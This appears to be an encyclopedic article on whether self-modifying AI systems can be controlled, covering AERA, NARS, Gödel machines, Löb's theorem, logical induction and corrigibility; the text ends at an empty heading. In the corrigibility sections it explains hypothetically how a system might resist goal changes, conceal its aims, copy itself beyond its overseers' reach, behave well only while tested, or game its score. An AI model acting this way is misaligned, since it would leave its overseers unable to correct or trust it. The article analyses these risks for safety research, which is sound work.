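# Controllability Arguments for Self-Modifying Systems in the Artificial General Intelligence Research Tradition

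## Systems that keep rewriting themselves, and what controlling them means

In artificial intelligence, a self-modifying system is a computer system that makes lasting changes to its own knowledge, learning methods, program code or goals. Unlike ordinary software, which changes when a programmer changes it, a self-modifying system keeps changing in response to what it encounters after its designers release it, so nobody can determine its later behaviour from its original code. Researchers in the field have long worried about whether people can keep such a system under control. One small group thinks people can, and has spent about twenty years designing systems on that assumption.

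The group formed around the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) well before the large AI companies adopted it. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University and an early member, tells its history in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction that he still updates. He describes how mainstream AI drifted in the 1970s and 1980s from thinking machines to special-purpose programs. In 2001 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began collecting chapters for a book that would return to the older aim. It came out in 2006, the same year that about 40 researchers met for a first workshop. A yearly conference followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009. The members have never settled on a common objective or technique, but they agree that intelligence should be studied as a whole. Many of them therefore build cognitive architectures, which are complete designs in which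 reasoning, learning, planning and action run together in one system. Deep learning, which produced today's leading models, developed mostly outside the group, and Wang complains that the public now treats "AGI" and "large language model" as synonyms.

Few researchers work in the AGI tradition. The AGI Society, in *The 19th Annual AGI Conference*, reports over 500 attendees a year, including those who watch online. The 2026 proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Iklé, Franz and colleagues, 2026), contain 60 full papers selected from 167 submissions. By comparison, NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine learning conference, received 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290.

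Even fewer people work on controlling self-modification. Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University and Eric Nivel lead the work on AERA (the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), which learns small executable models from experience. Bas Steunebrink, of the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, worked with them. Wang builds NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, whose beliefs and derived goals all depend on its experience. Goertzel chairs the AGI Society and has his own line of architectures. They know one another's work well, and some of them have published together, so their disagreements are easier to find than most.

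### Four things a system can change

The mildest kind of self-modification changes only what the system knows. NARS, for example, records how far the evidence supports each belief. If it is told about many black ravens and then a white one, it keeps the belief that ravens are black but records weaker support for it, and its way of reasoning stays the same.

A system may also change its program code. The coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) edits its own code. The system archives variants that still compile and can still edit code, and it derives later variants from them.

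Changing the learning method has further-reaching effects, because it alters how the system produces later changes. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent could rewrite the procedure that proposes modifications. In their runs, agents built a tracker of which versions had scored well and a memory of hypotheses about why, and consulted the memory before later edits. To test whether the method had improved, the team froze procedures that had evolved on two jobs, reviewing research papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then gave each procedure 50 attempts at a third job, building a program that grades olympiad-level mathematics. The best programs scored 0.63 on unseen test tasks, compared with 0 for the original procedure. Transferring the evolved procedure without the evolved task program gave 0.62, so nearly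 all of the benefit came from the method.

The starting program's score of zero makes the gains look slightly larger than they were. It scored nothing because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of any gain comes from learning the format. When the team let all the agents continue evolving for 200 rounds, those with an inherited procedure reached 0.64 and those without one reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results suggest that the inherited procedure mainly helped agents improve faster.

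Finally, a system can change its goals. Suppose a system meant to keep a building warm works out that it must keep the oil tank full, and goes on ordering oil after the building has switched to electric heating. It derived the goal of a full tank itself, and that goal no longer helps keep the building warm. *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012), an editorial that Wang co-wrote, sorts existing techniques by whether derived goals can become independent of the original ones. In classical search methods, they stay logically dependent, but in NARS and in AERA's forerunner, Ikon Flux, they may become independent.

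The editorial also ranks self-programming by depth. A system can compose new programs from a fixed stock of basic actions, add new basic actions, or change the principles by which it does either. Thórisson and colleagues acknowledge that each further level makes the system more flexible but also less stable and harder to analyse. They add that a self-programming system without a powerful set of guiding principles is worse off than a conventional one, because it can go wrong in more ways. They expect the levels to end with one that directs the changes but does not itself change. In the hyperagent experiments, that level is the outer loop, which consists of a frozen language model, fixed tests and, in the main runs, a fixed rule for choosing which agents produce descendants.

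### Insufficient knowledge and resources

These researchers think it is hopeless to try to avoid all this by writing down in advance everything a general-purpose system should do and allowing nothing else. Their reason is a premise that Wang calls the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources, or AIKR.

Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources for the problems at hand. He turns this shortage into three requirements. The system must be finite and manage its own roughly constant capacity. It must work in real time, since new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It must also be open, with no restriction on the content of what people may tell it or ask of it. His online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives examples of how ordinary computers fail these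 requirements. When a disk fills up, the user, not the machine, decides what to delete. If an algorithm needs three seconds, a user who can wait only two usually gets nothing.

AIKR is stronger than the "bounded rationality" of the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, from which it partly descends. A system can be bounded and still have enough resources for every task it accepts, as a pocket calculator does, if it turns down whatever it cannot handle. An open system cannot turn tasks down in this way.

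Wang concludes that under AIKR no solution is absolutely correct or optimal. No amount of past support guarantees a prediction, because the future is open. The system also lacks the time to consider every possibility it knows to be relevant, so it may miss a better answer. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) adopt the same assumption and promise only a best effort from their systems. They add that nobody can fully describe a rich domain in advance, since it may enter states that neither the system nor its designers have ever seen.

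The designer instead supplies a seed, a small amount of code, knowledge and goals from which the system builds up the rest by experience. Some of the system has to be innate because, as Nivel and colleagues acknowledge, no system can start from nothing. Similarly, the inference rules and control routines of NARS are mostly built in, while its beliefs, goals and skills are stored in memory and can be revised.

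Not everyone accepts AIKR as part of the definition of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose theoretical agent AIXI has unlimited computing power, called resource limits in such a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that a machine would not be unintelligent just because it was extremely powerful. Wang disagrees, but the dispute has little bearing on control, because the argument against complete specification needs only the premise that actual machines run short of time and knowledge, which is not in dispute.

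It is less clear how much the argument rules out. It counts against any guarantee about outcomes in an open world, but designers may still be able to guarantee properties of the program itself, such as that it never overwrites a particular block of its own memory. Such a guarantee does not depend on predicting the world. The tradition already relies on this distinction, since AERA and NARS both have parts that are supposed to stay as their designers left them.

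The researchers also limit their claims. Nivel and colleagues restrict AERA to missions that do not require rigorous determinism. Wang says that a conventional program is usually simpler and more efficient in fairly static surroundings, and that nothing works in a completely unpredictable environment. His standard of success is more awkward for safety, because he judges an adjustment by earlier experience. A change that fits the past therefore counts as adaptive even when it makes matters worse.

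### Three meanings of control

People in this debate who call a system controllable may mean that someone can command or stop it, that its designers have built limits into it, or that someone can predict how it will develop. An argument for one of these is often presented as an argument for the others.

If control means obedience, AERA's designers deliberately gave some of it up. Nivel and colleagues say that no external operator can directly control their kind of system. It accepts indirect instructions, which it evaluates in light of what it currently knows, as a human would. They present this as part of what autonomy means. Whether an operator can cut the power is a separate question.

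They put their confidence in three limits: the system's mission, with its associated goals and constraints; its architecture; and its available resources and knowledge. The architectural limit matters most. The system must never be able to rewrite certain parts of itself, above all the management of its motivations, because a system that could edit this part might get around every constraint its designers had imposed. Zhang and colleagues use more external limits. Their agents run in sealed software containers with restricted memory and time and no general network access, and cannot see the test tasks. Hiding the test tasks prevents them from leaking directly, though the team notes that an agent could still game the score it trains on.

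Prediction is the hardest to achieve. An AERA system may respond differently when a situation recurs because it has learned in the meantime, and NARS may take a different path through a task it has done before. A test result therefore describes the system at the time of the test and is a less reliable guide to how it will behave after another month of experience. Zhang and colleagues record every prompt, code change and failure, which allows an audit afterwards, but they warn that such systems could evolve far faster than people can audit or interpret them.

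Someone may be able to predict, direct, limit or stop a system without being able to do all four. A boulder rolling downhill is predictable, but no one can direct it. The owner of a program in a sealed container with an off switch can limit and stop it, yet may have no idea what it will soon become. The same distinction applies to "bounded recursive self-improvement". A rule about which parts a system may rewrite limits the system, but is not enough to predict how capable it will become within that limit, or how fast. Concluding that growth will be predictable requires a further premise.

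### The disagreement, and the systems it now concerns

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, mostly want strong assurance before a capable system rewrites itself, because a mistake in its goals may be hard to correct afterwards. The AGI researchers reply that under AIKR nobody can have complete assurance, and that growth can be bounded and predictable enough without it. They disagree about how to achieve this. Nivel, Thórisson and Steunebrink rely on fixed motivations and on small changes that the system can reverse. Wang expects goals to shift with experience whatever the designer does, so he relies on education and offers no guarantee. Goertzel would let even top-level goals change, at a controlled pace. Wang also concludes that regulators should distinguish systems whose behaviour is settled at design time from systems that acquire their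 moral knowledge after they start to run.

For most of the tradition's history, this argument was about designs and small prototypes. It now concerns running systems, most of which came from outside the tradition. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Licheng Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, and 74% of them dated from 2026. The sample favours recent work, so the percentage overstates the surge. Still, in the part of the sample used to measure growth, output rose from single digits per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 papers in the second quarter of 2026. The tradition overlaps a little with this outside work. Tatiana Shavrina of Meta, who co-wrote *Hyperagents*, gave a keynote at the 2025 AGI conference.

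Chen and colleagues separate systems that improve against a fixed, external standard from systems that also alter the standard, and nearly all the work they found uses a fixed standard. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a separate survey with the same main title, finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. Wen concludes that unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement is not yet established. The hyperagents fit this description. They rewrite their memory, code and method of improvement, while people still decide what counts as a better agent. Zhang and colleagues say that keeping the evaluation and selection rules fixed helps stability and safety. They also see letting the agents modify those rules as a promising next step, and have already run preliminary experiments on the selection rule.

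## The alignment researchers' case for assurance before a system rewrites itself

Alignment researchers want assurance before a capable system rewrites itself because every later version may inherit an early mistake, including the versions meant to catch mistakes. They cite results in logic about what a system can prove about its successor, and they argue that a system with faulty goals may become impossible to correct.

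### A machine that waits for a proof

The purest design of this kind predates most alignment research. In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), who worked at IDSIA, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code only if it first proves the rewrite useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired the design.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, which deals with the outside world and may do so poorly. The other searches for proofs. The proof searcher's axioms describe the hardware instruction by instruction, the machine's initial code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. A program can contain a full description of itself without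 circularity, just as a program can print its own source code.

The searcher writes proofs by running small programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A technique can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying an inference rule or recording the present contents of some part of memory, so it cannot add an invalid step. Each technique has a prior probability p, which is higher for shorter programs, and the search proceeds in phases. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique whose p is at least 1/2ⁱ for p × 2ⁱ steps. A technique with probability 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. Schmidhuber proves that this schedule is slower than running the best technique alone by at most a constant factor, but that constant is roughly 1/p, or about 10²⁰ for a technique of 20 instructions drawn from a set of ten.

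Along with the proof, a technique proposes a replacement program. The proof must end in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

utility of switching to the replacement at time t > utility of not switching at time t

When the last line of a proof has this form, a checking routine confirms that t has not passed, sets a single bit from 0 to 1, waits for t and transfers control to the replacement. The system can rewrite itself only through this routine. The replacement may then overwrite everything except the parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. It may even overwrite the problem solver and the proof searcher.

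Schmidhuber's main theorem implies that such a machine will not take the first small improvement it finds and miss a larger one. Not switching means continuing the search, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes the value of any better rewrite that the search would find later. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, provided that the axioms are consistent. The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, without calculating either. It may be easy to prove, for instance, that doubling the speed of a subroutine saves more time than installing the faster version takes.

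Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must pass over any improvement whose value it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. He adds that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. That seems too quick, since people regularly adopt improvements they cannot prove useful and often find out soon enough whether they were right. The guarantee also depends on the utility function, and a Gödel machine with a badly chosen one would become provably better at pursuing the wrong goal. The design offers alignment researchers a chain of rewrites in which each version must meet the previous version's standard.

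### Why such a machine cannot fully trust its successor

In a chain like this, each version has to verify that the next can be trusted. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did this work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that led theoretical alignment research.

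A system cannot work out in detail what a more intelligent successor will do, because it would have to be as intelligent as the successor to do so. It has to reason about the successor in general terms. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this "Vingean reflection", after the writer Vernor Vinge. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue reasoned in a similar way. They could not have predicted its moves without being world-class players themselves, but they knew from the code that it was trying to win.

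*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) presents a small model of the situation in which an agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion if it comes with a valid proof, in some formal theory T, that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. Otherwise, the agent takes the default. Fallenstein and Soares connect this with Goertzel's description of a safe AGI as "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The proof requirement lets the agent benefit from the component's suggestions while keeping out destructive ones.

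Now suppose the suggestion is to rewrite the agent into a new version that has the same design, uses the same theory T and has a default at least as good as the old one. A human would defend the rewrite as follows:

1. The new version will either take its default action or take an action that, according to a proof in T, is at least as good.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So the new version will do at least as well as its own default, and therefore at least as well as the old default.

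The old version has to produce this argument itself, as a proof in T. It can establish the first step by inspecting the new code. The second step is the problem, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let P be any statement in its language. Löb's theorem is then:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

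So T can certify its own reliability about P only when it can already prove P.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", and add "not P" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove P, which is equivalent to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must then be inconsistent. Since adding "not P" to T produces a contradiction, T proves P.

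The Löbian obstacle leaves the agent's designer with two bad options. If she adds the second step of the human argument to T as an axiom covering every statement, then by Löb's theorem T proves every statement, including false ones. T would prove, for example, that the new default is the worst policy available, so any alternative would pass the check. If she leaves the axiom out, the agent reasons soundly but cannot use this argument to approve a successor that relies on T, even when the rewrite is obviously safe.

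Fallenstein and Soares use a short story to show that too much self-trust causes trouble even without formal proofs. An agent's only goal is to have a certain button pressed, no matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a good argument for waiting longer. Either way the button will get pressed, so waiting is fine. Every later self reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button. An agent limited to standard set theory presses it at once because it cannot trust its later self. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle has to avoid reintroducing this "procrastination paradox".

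The Gödel machine also faces this obstacle. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but only a mathematician outside the machine can make that assumption, and the machine cannot prove it. Fallenstein and Soares point out that, for all the machine can prove, its unmodified version might be inconsistent, and an inconsistent prover might approve anything, including, by luck, the best possible policy. Their method therefore gives the machine no way to show that a rewrite is strictly better than making no change.

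A system can still make rewrites that replace judgement with a fixed routine. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward while the initial program is still busy with a long set-up phase. A short proof shows that abandoning the set-up to press the lever is better, and that proof does not seem to require trust in a later prover. The difficulty is with successors that will keep making their own judgements, which are mostly the kind an intelligent system would want.

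### What later work repaired

Fallenstein and Soares describe one simple repair, which starts from standard set theory and builds a sequence of theories, each adding the assumption that the previous one is reliable. An agent using the seventh theory above set theory can approve a successor that uses the sixth, which can approve one that uses the fifth, and so on. This avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem because no theory has to prove its own reliability. After seven rewrites, however, the agent is left with standard set theory and cannot justify further rewrites in this way.

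Fallenstein had already found an ascending sequence of theories in which each proves the next reliable, but only for statements that something holds at every time, where a computer can check each case. "Up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" is a suitable case. An agent that moves up this sequence can justify rewrites indefinitely. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also contained two constructions in which every agent can justify the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. *Paradoxes of rational agency* also raises the possibility of restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. AERA's designers impose the same kind of restriction, though not to escape Löb's theorem.

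The inventors of these constructions were not satisfied with them. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI summer workshop, records that the existing solutions handled both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox but were "by no means satisfactory". It had become harder to see what was wrong with them because no example was left that defeated them. A later paper, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, and proposes two replacements.

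Real systems rely on probabilities far more than on proofs, but requiring an agent only to be confident in its successor does not automatically remove the obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares report that an early probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) made more progress in *Logical Induction*. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and refines them as it computes. They treat each statement as a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and its probability as the share's price. The algorithm must set prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits. From this one condition they derive many properties of good reasoning.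 For instance, if distant digits of pi are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one is a 7. It also comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

That fixes the problem only for beliefs, and only in the long run. When Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their algorithm learns something "in a timely manner", they mean that for any margin of error there is a day after which its probabilities stay within the margin, but they put no limit on how late that day may be. An agent considering a rewrite tomorrow would need to know whether that day has already come. They also describe the algorithm as wasteful of resources and "ultimately impractical". Because it does not make decisions, as they note, it can have good beliefs about a successor but no way to choose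 one.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) tried to add the decisions using updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation it would face. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The result is almost trivial if the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation, because it then has no later decisions to trust. Their more interesting theorem covers an agent that decides case by case and knows its decision procedure but not what it will choose later.

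The theorem needs strong assumptions. A self-modification may change only one response to one situation, and may not set off further self-modifications. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call the limits on self-modification "obviously severe" and expect realistic theorems to keep some of them, because an agent cannot learn the value of a change that alters it permanently. It never reaches a point where it has seen all the consequences, which is a problem for anyone who plans to judge changes by their results.

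Some critics thought the whole approach misguided. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that an agent's proofs about its environment start from assumed probabilities, and so are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but defend it for reasoning about the source code of a future version, where an agent may want very high confidence in some specific property. MIRI likewise doubted that real agents would act entirely on proofs, and used proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning. On this reading, the Löbian obstacle is good evidence that self-trust is harder to justify than it looks, but much weaker evidence that practical systems will fail to get past the obstacle.

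### Why a mistake may be impossible to correct

Assurance before a rewrite matters largely because people may not always be able to repair a system after a bad one. Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), gave reasons for this doubt. They argued that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, a claim Bostrom called the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent with almost any goal will achieve more of it if it continues to exist and has more resources. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, cites a more mundane example, Omohundro's prediction that a self-improving system will move resources from the subsystems that gain least from them to those that gain most.

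The means that matters most for self-modification is protecting the present goal. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system aims to maximise the number of operations, and the managers decide that it should maximise recoveries instead. If the system plans ahead, it evaluates this change by its present goal, as it evaluates everything else. It would schedule fewer operations after the change, so it counts the change as a loss that is worth some effort to prevent. The system needs only the ability to foresee the change and compare outcomes, not emotions or a survival instinct. A weak system could do nothing about the decision, but a capable one might conceal its aims or copy itself to a computer that the managers do not control.

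The argument assumes that a system chooses actions by their expected effect on a lasting goal and understands that people can modify it. Many programs meet neither condition, and Tom Everitt and colleagues later worked out more precisely which agents would protect their goals. Where the argument applies, a designer who has chosen the right goals wants the system to keep them through every rewrite, but if the goals are slightly wrong, the system will keep the error too.

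A system is called corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, even though its goals would normally give it a reason to resist. Soares, Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Yudkowsky set out the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible system should also not manipulate its makers. Demski and colleagues write that it should not want to interfere at all, either to prevent the change or to encourage it.

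A shutdown button shows why this is difficult. Suppose an agent has one utility function for normal operation and another that rewards shutting down once someone has pressed the button. If the agent expects more utility from shutting down, it has a reason to make people press the button, perhaps by frightening them; if it expects less, it has a reason to stop them. Soares and colleagues considered adding a correction that makes the agent expect the same utility in both cases. The agent then has no reason to cause or prevent a press, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to ensure that any new agent it builds will obey it. They found no proposal that met all their requirements. The lack of a reason to build obedient successors is especially serious for a self-modifying system, which could be corrigible today and lose that property at its next rewrite.

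Engineers usually learn from failure. When a bridge collapses, they study the wreckage and build a better one. Alignment researchers fear that a capable system with faulty goals would try to stop people from correcting it, leaving them unable to act on what its failure taught them. Testing beforehand may not be enough. A system that understands that people will modify it if it misbehaves in a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over. Testing a system too weak to understand this avoids that problem, but may reveal little about the stronger system it will become.

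Small risks also accumulate over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging the system's goals beyond repair, the chance of such damage over a thousand rewrites is 63%. The same error rate may be tolerable if people can notice and undo most of the damage, and the AGI researchers who favour small reversible changes are counting on that.

### Proof, testing and the two branches of alignment research

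Mainstream alignment research has a theoretical and an empirical branch. Theoretical researchers, including those at MIRI who did the work on Löb's theorem, look for designs whose safety they could explain and ideally prove. Empirical researchers, whose approach dominates at the AI laboratories in 2026, train models towards the behaviour they want, test them before release and monitor them in use. They also worry about instrumental convergence and corrigibility, but they do not wait for a proof that each new model is safe.

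The AGI tradition's objections to proof therefore apply only to the theoretical branch. Yampolskiy reports Nivel and Thórisson's view that self-programming must proceed by experiment because proofs of correctness are intractable. The researchers behind Experience-based AI (EXPAI) object to requiring proof in advance on similar grounds. A laboratory that judges its next model by testing it can accept these objections, but may still disagree with the AGI researchers about how much evidence a change requires and what people could do if that evidence was misleading.

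Testing has formal limits too. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) analysed automated gates, which are programs that accept or reject proposed updates to an AI system. A gate might be a test suite, an automated reviewer or a reward model (a model that scores another system's behaviour). They prove that, for arbitrary programs, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject every other update.

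The proof constructs a candidate that the gate must misjudge. Suppose the current agent scores 0 on some task. The candidate runs the gate on its own code, then scores 0 if the gate accepts it, which is no improvement, and 1 if the gate rejects it, which is a real improvement. A randomized gate also fails, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. So does a gate that only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals instead of judging each one.

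Researchers can recover a guarantee by limiting how long each test runs and how many candidates the system may propose. A program can then check every candidate, but the guarantee covers only the score on the limited test. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which each update raises that score but lowers the true score.

Despite the impossibility result, a gate can avoid every false approval if it also rejects some good updates. A gate that rejects everything does this trivially. The Gödel machine is a cautious gate that is reliable to the extent that its axioms are true, but it misses improvements it cannot prove. Schmidhuber also argued that objections from undecidability concern infinite domains, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events in a limited life. The chain with the falling true score is harder to dismiss, because people usually run a system for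 much longer than they test it. It is as much a problem for a laboratory's tests as for experience-based verification, in which a system accepts or rejects a change by observing how it performs over time. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies both the Löbian obstacle and undecidability to self-improving systems, gives up exact self-verification and aims for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

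Schmidhuber has worked on both sides of the dispute over proof. His Gödel machine needs axioms that describe its environment well enough to support useful proofs. AERA's designers assume that nobody can write such axioms for an open world. Schmidhuber co-authored *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, the 2013 AERA paper, and later the EXPAI work with Steunebrink and Thórisson.

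## AERA: growth from a seed inside fixed limits

AERA changes itself without first proving that the change will help. It adds a piece of knowledge, counts how often that knowledge turns out to be right, and deletes it if it is right too rarely. The idea goes back to at least 2009, when Nivel and Thórisson's *Self-Programming* introduced Ikon Flux, AERA's forerunner, and defined autonomy as a process in which a system programs itself. In 2013, Nivel and colleagues described the full architecture and a working prototype. They wanted controllers that could run machinery such as robots, cars and power grids for long periods without help from their designers.

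AERA has two main parts. The executive is a fixed program that runs code, schedules work and assembles new code. The memory holds everything else: the system's observations, expectations, goals and learned code. The system grows by adding to the memory and deleting from it.

### Facts, models and drives

Suppose an AERA system runs a greenhouse. The simplest item in its memory is a fact, such as the air being at 27 degrees. Each fact has a likelihood between 0 and 1 and a time interval, in microseconds, during which the system treats it as true. A counter-fact records that something did not appear. Predictions and goals use the same format, so a goal is a fact about a desired state, with a period in which to reach it.

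AERA stores its know-how as models. A model links two patterns, a cause on the left and an effect on the right, such as "the vent opens" and "the air cools". When an observation matches the left side, the executive runs the model forwards and predicts that the air will cool. When a goal matches the right side, the executive runs the same model backwards and produces the subgoal of opening the vent. That subgoal may match the right side of another model, in which case the executive repeats the process until it reaches a command that a device can carry out. The device then reports what it actually did. If the vent sticks halfway, the system receives "half open" as an ordinary observation and can learn from it.

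Each model contains small equations that calculate values forward from the current state or backward from a goal. If the air starts at 27 degrees and cools at 0.2 degrees a minute, the forward equation gives 25 degrees after ten minutes. The backward equation starts from the goal, say 24 degrees in ten minutes, and gives the cooling rate needed to reach it, 0.3 degrees a minute. The 2013 version could learn only linear equations, which it applied repeatedly to approximate other relationships.

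Models can also be about other models. Opening the vent does not help when the air outside is hotter than the air inside, and the system can store this as a model whose right side is the failure of the vent model. Before running the vent model, the executive compares the strongest reason to expect failure with the strongest reason to expect success.

The designer writes the system's top-level goals, called drives. A drive often describes something that no sensor can detect, such as "keep operating successfully", an example from Nivel and colleagues. So the designer also writes a few top-level models, which tie each drive to something observable, such as a reward from the system's owner. In the greenhouse, the drive might be healthy plants, and a top-level model might count any air temperature between 18 and 25 degrees as success. This model matters as much for control as the drive does. If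 the plants are dying of a fungus at 22 degrees, the system cannot tell that it is failing. The drives, top-level models, some basic commands and a little starting knowledge make up the seed.

### How it learns, and what it does first

AERA learns from surprises, which occur when a goal succeeds although no model predicted the success, or when a prediction fails. Whenever the system creates a goal or a prediction, the executive starts a small program that stores relevant inputs until the deadline. If the outcome is a surprise, this program discards the inputs that existing models account for and builds a candidate model from each remaining input, with the surprising event as the effect. Nivel and colleagues admit that this method is closer to guessing than to proving. It relies on the rule of thumb that whatever came earlier was the cause.

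Suppose the vent opens and the air gets warmer. The stored inputs show that it was 33 degrees outside, that a lorry had just parked by the door and that a worker had switched on a radio. AERA can add an exception to the vent model for each of these and use later predictions to test which ones hold. It also generalises as it sees more cases. In an example from Nivel and colleagues, a system sees two yellow buses with different licence plates reach the university on line 19. It creates a rule that allows any plate and has a starting reliability of 2/3. If plates do not matter, the general rule should outlast the two specific ones.

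All this guessing creates far more work than a computer can do, so the executive has to rank it. Each job consists of running one program on one input, and its priority depends partly on how soon the input's deadline falls:

urgency = 1 − time left / (longest time left for any input + U)

The constant U only stops the least urgent input from scoring zero. If two inputs have deadlines two and eight minutes away and U is two minutes, their urgencies are 0.8 and 0.2. The executive then multiplies urgency by likelihood:

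expected value = urgency × likelihood

A prediction's likelihood is the product of the reliabilities of the models in the chain that led to it. Three models with a reliability of 0.9 each give 0.73, and ten give 0.35. For a goal, the executive also lowers the value if the desired state will probably come about anyway.

Finally, the executive multiplies the expected value by the utility of the model that would process the input. When the input is an observation or a prediction, the utility is high if the model has produced valuable goals that the system has not yet achieved. AERA therefore spends little time on accurate predictions that are irrelevant to its goals. Low-priority jobs wait when the computer is busy and may never run, but more speculative jobs can run when it has spare capacity.

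### How a poor model loses its place

For every prediction, the executive creates a monitor that checks at the deadline whether the prediction came true. The results feed into the reliability of the model behind it:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

Adding 1 to the denominator keeps models with short track records from ranking high. A model that was right in its only prediction scores 0.5, while one that was right in 9 out of 10 scores 9/11, or about 0.82.

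The executive suspends a model when its score falls below the higher of two thresholds. A suspended model produces no subgoals. It can still make predictions, but these are silent, meaning that no active model can use them. The monitor keeps scoring the silent predictions, so the model can become active again if its score recovers. If the score falls below the lower threshold, the executive deletes the model and everything that depended on it.

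Suppose the vent model has been right 9 times out of 10 when a heatwave begins, and that there is no outdoor thermometer from which the system could learn the exception. The vent model now fails every time. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.4, chosen for illustration, its record develops as follows:

| Record | Success rate | Reliability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 9/11 = 0.82 | active |
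| 9 of 11 | 0.82 | 9/12 = 0.75 | active |
| 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 9/13 = 0.69 | suspended |
| 9 of 15 | 0.60 | 9/16 = 0.56 | suspended |
| 9 of 22 | 0.41 | 9/23 = 0.39 | deleted |

If the heatwave ends when the record stands at 9 of 15, eight correct silent predictions in a row bring the reliability to 17/24, or 0.71, and the model returns to service. But an open vent is needed to trigger each silent prediction, and the suspended model no longer prompts the system to open the vent. Unless a gardener opens it by hand or another model leads the system to open it, the record stops at 9 of 12 and the model stays suspended regardless of the weather.

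Nivel and colleagues noticed a different problem. A long record makes a model's reliability slow to change. A model that has been right 900 times out of 1,000 would have to fail 285 times in a row before its reliability fell below 0.7. They therefore base the decision to suspend or restore a model on a temporary reliability, calculated from a fixed number of trials instead of the full record. When the environment changes, the system can then suspend an old model without waiting for hundreds of failures.

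When its computer is overloaded, AERA can also delete the models it has gone longest without using. This is usually sensible, but a greenhouse controller's models for responding to a fire could be among the first deleted.

### Why its designers think small changes are safe

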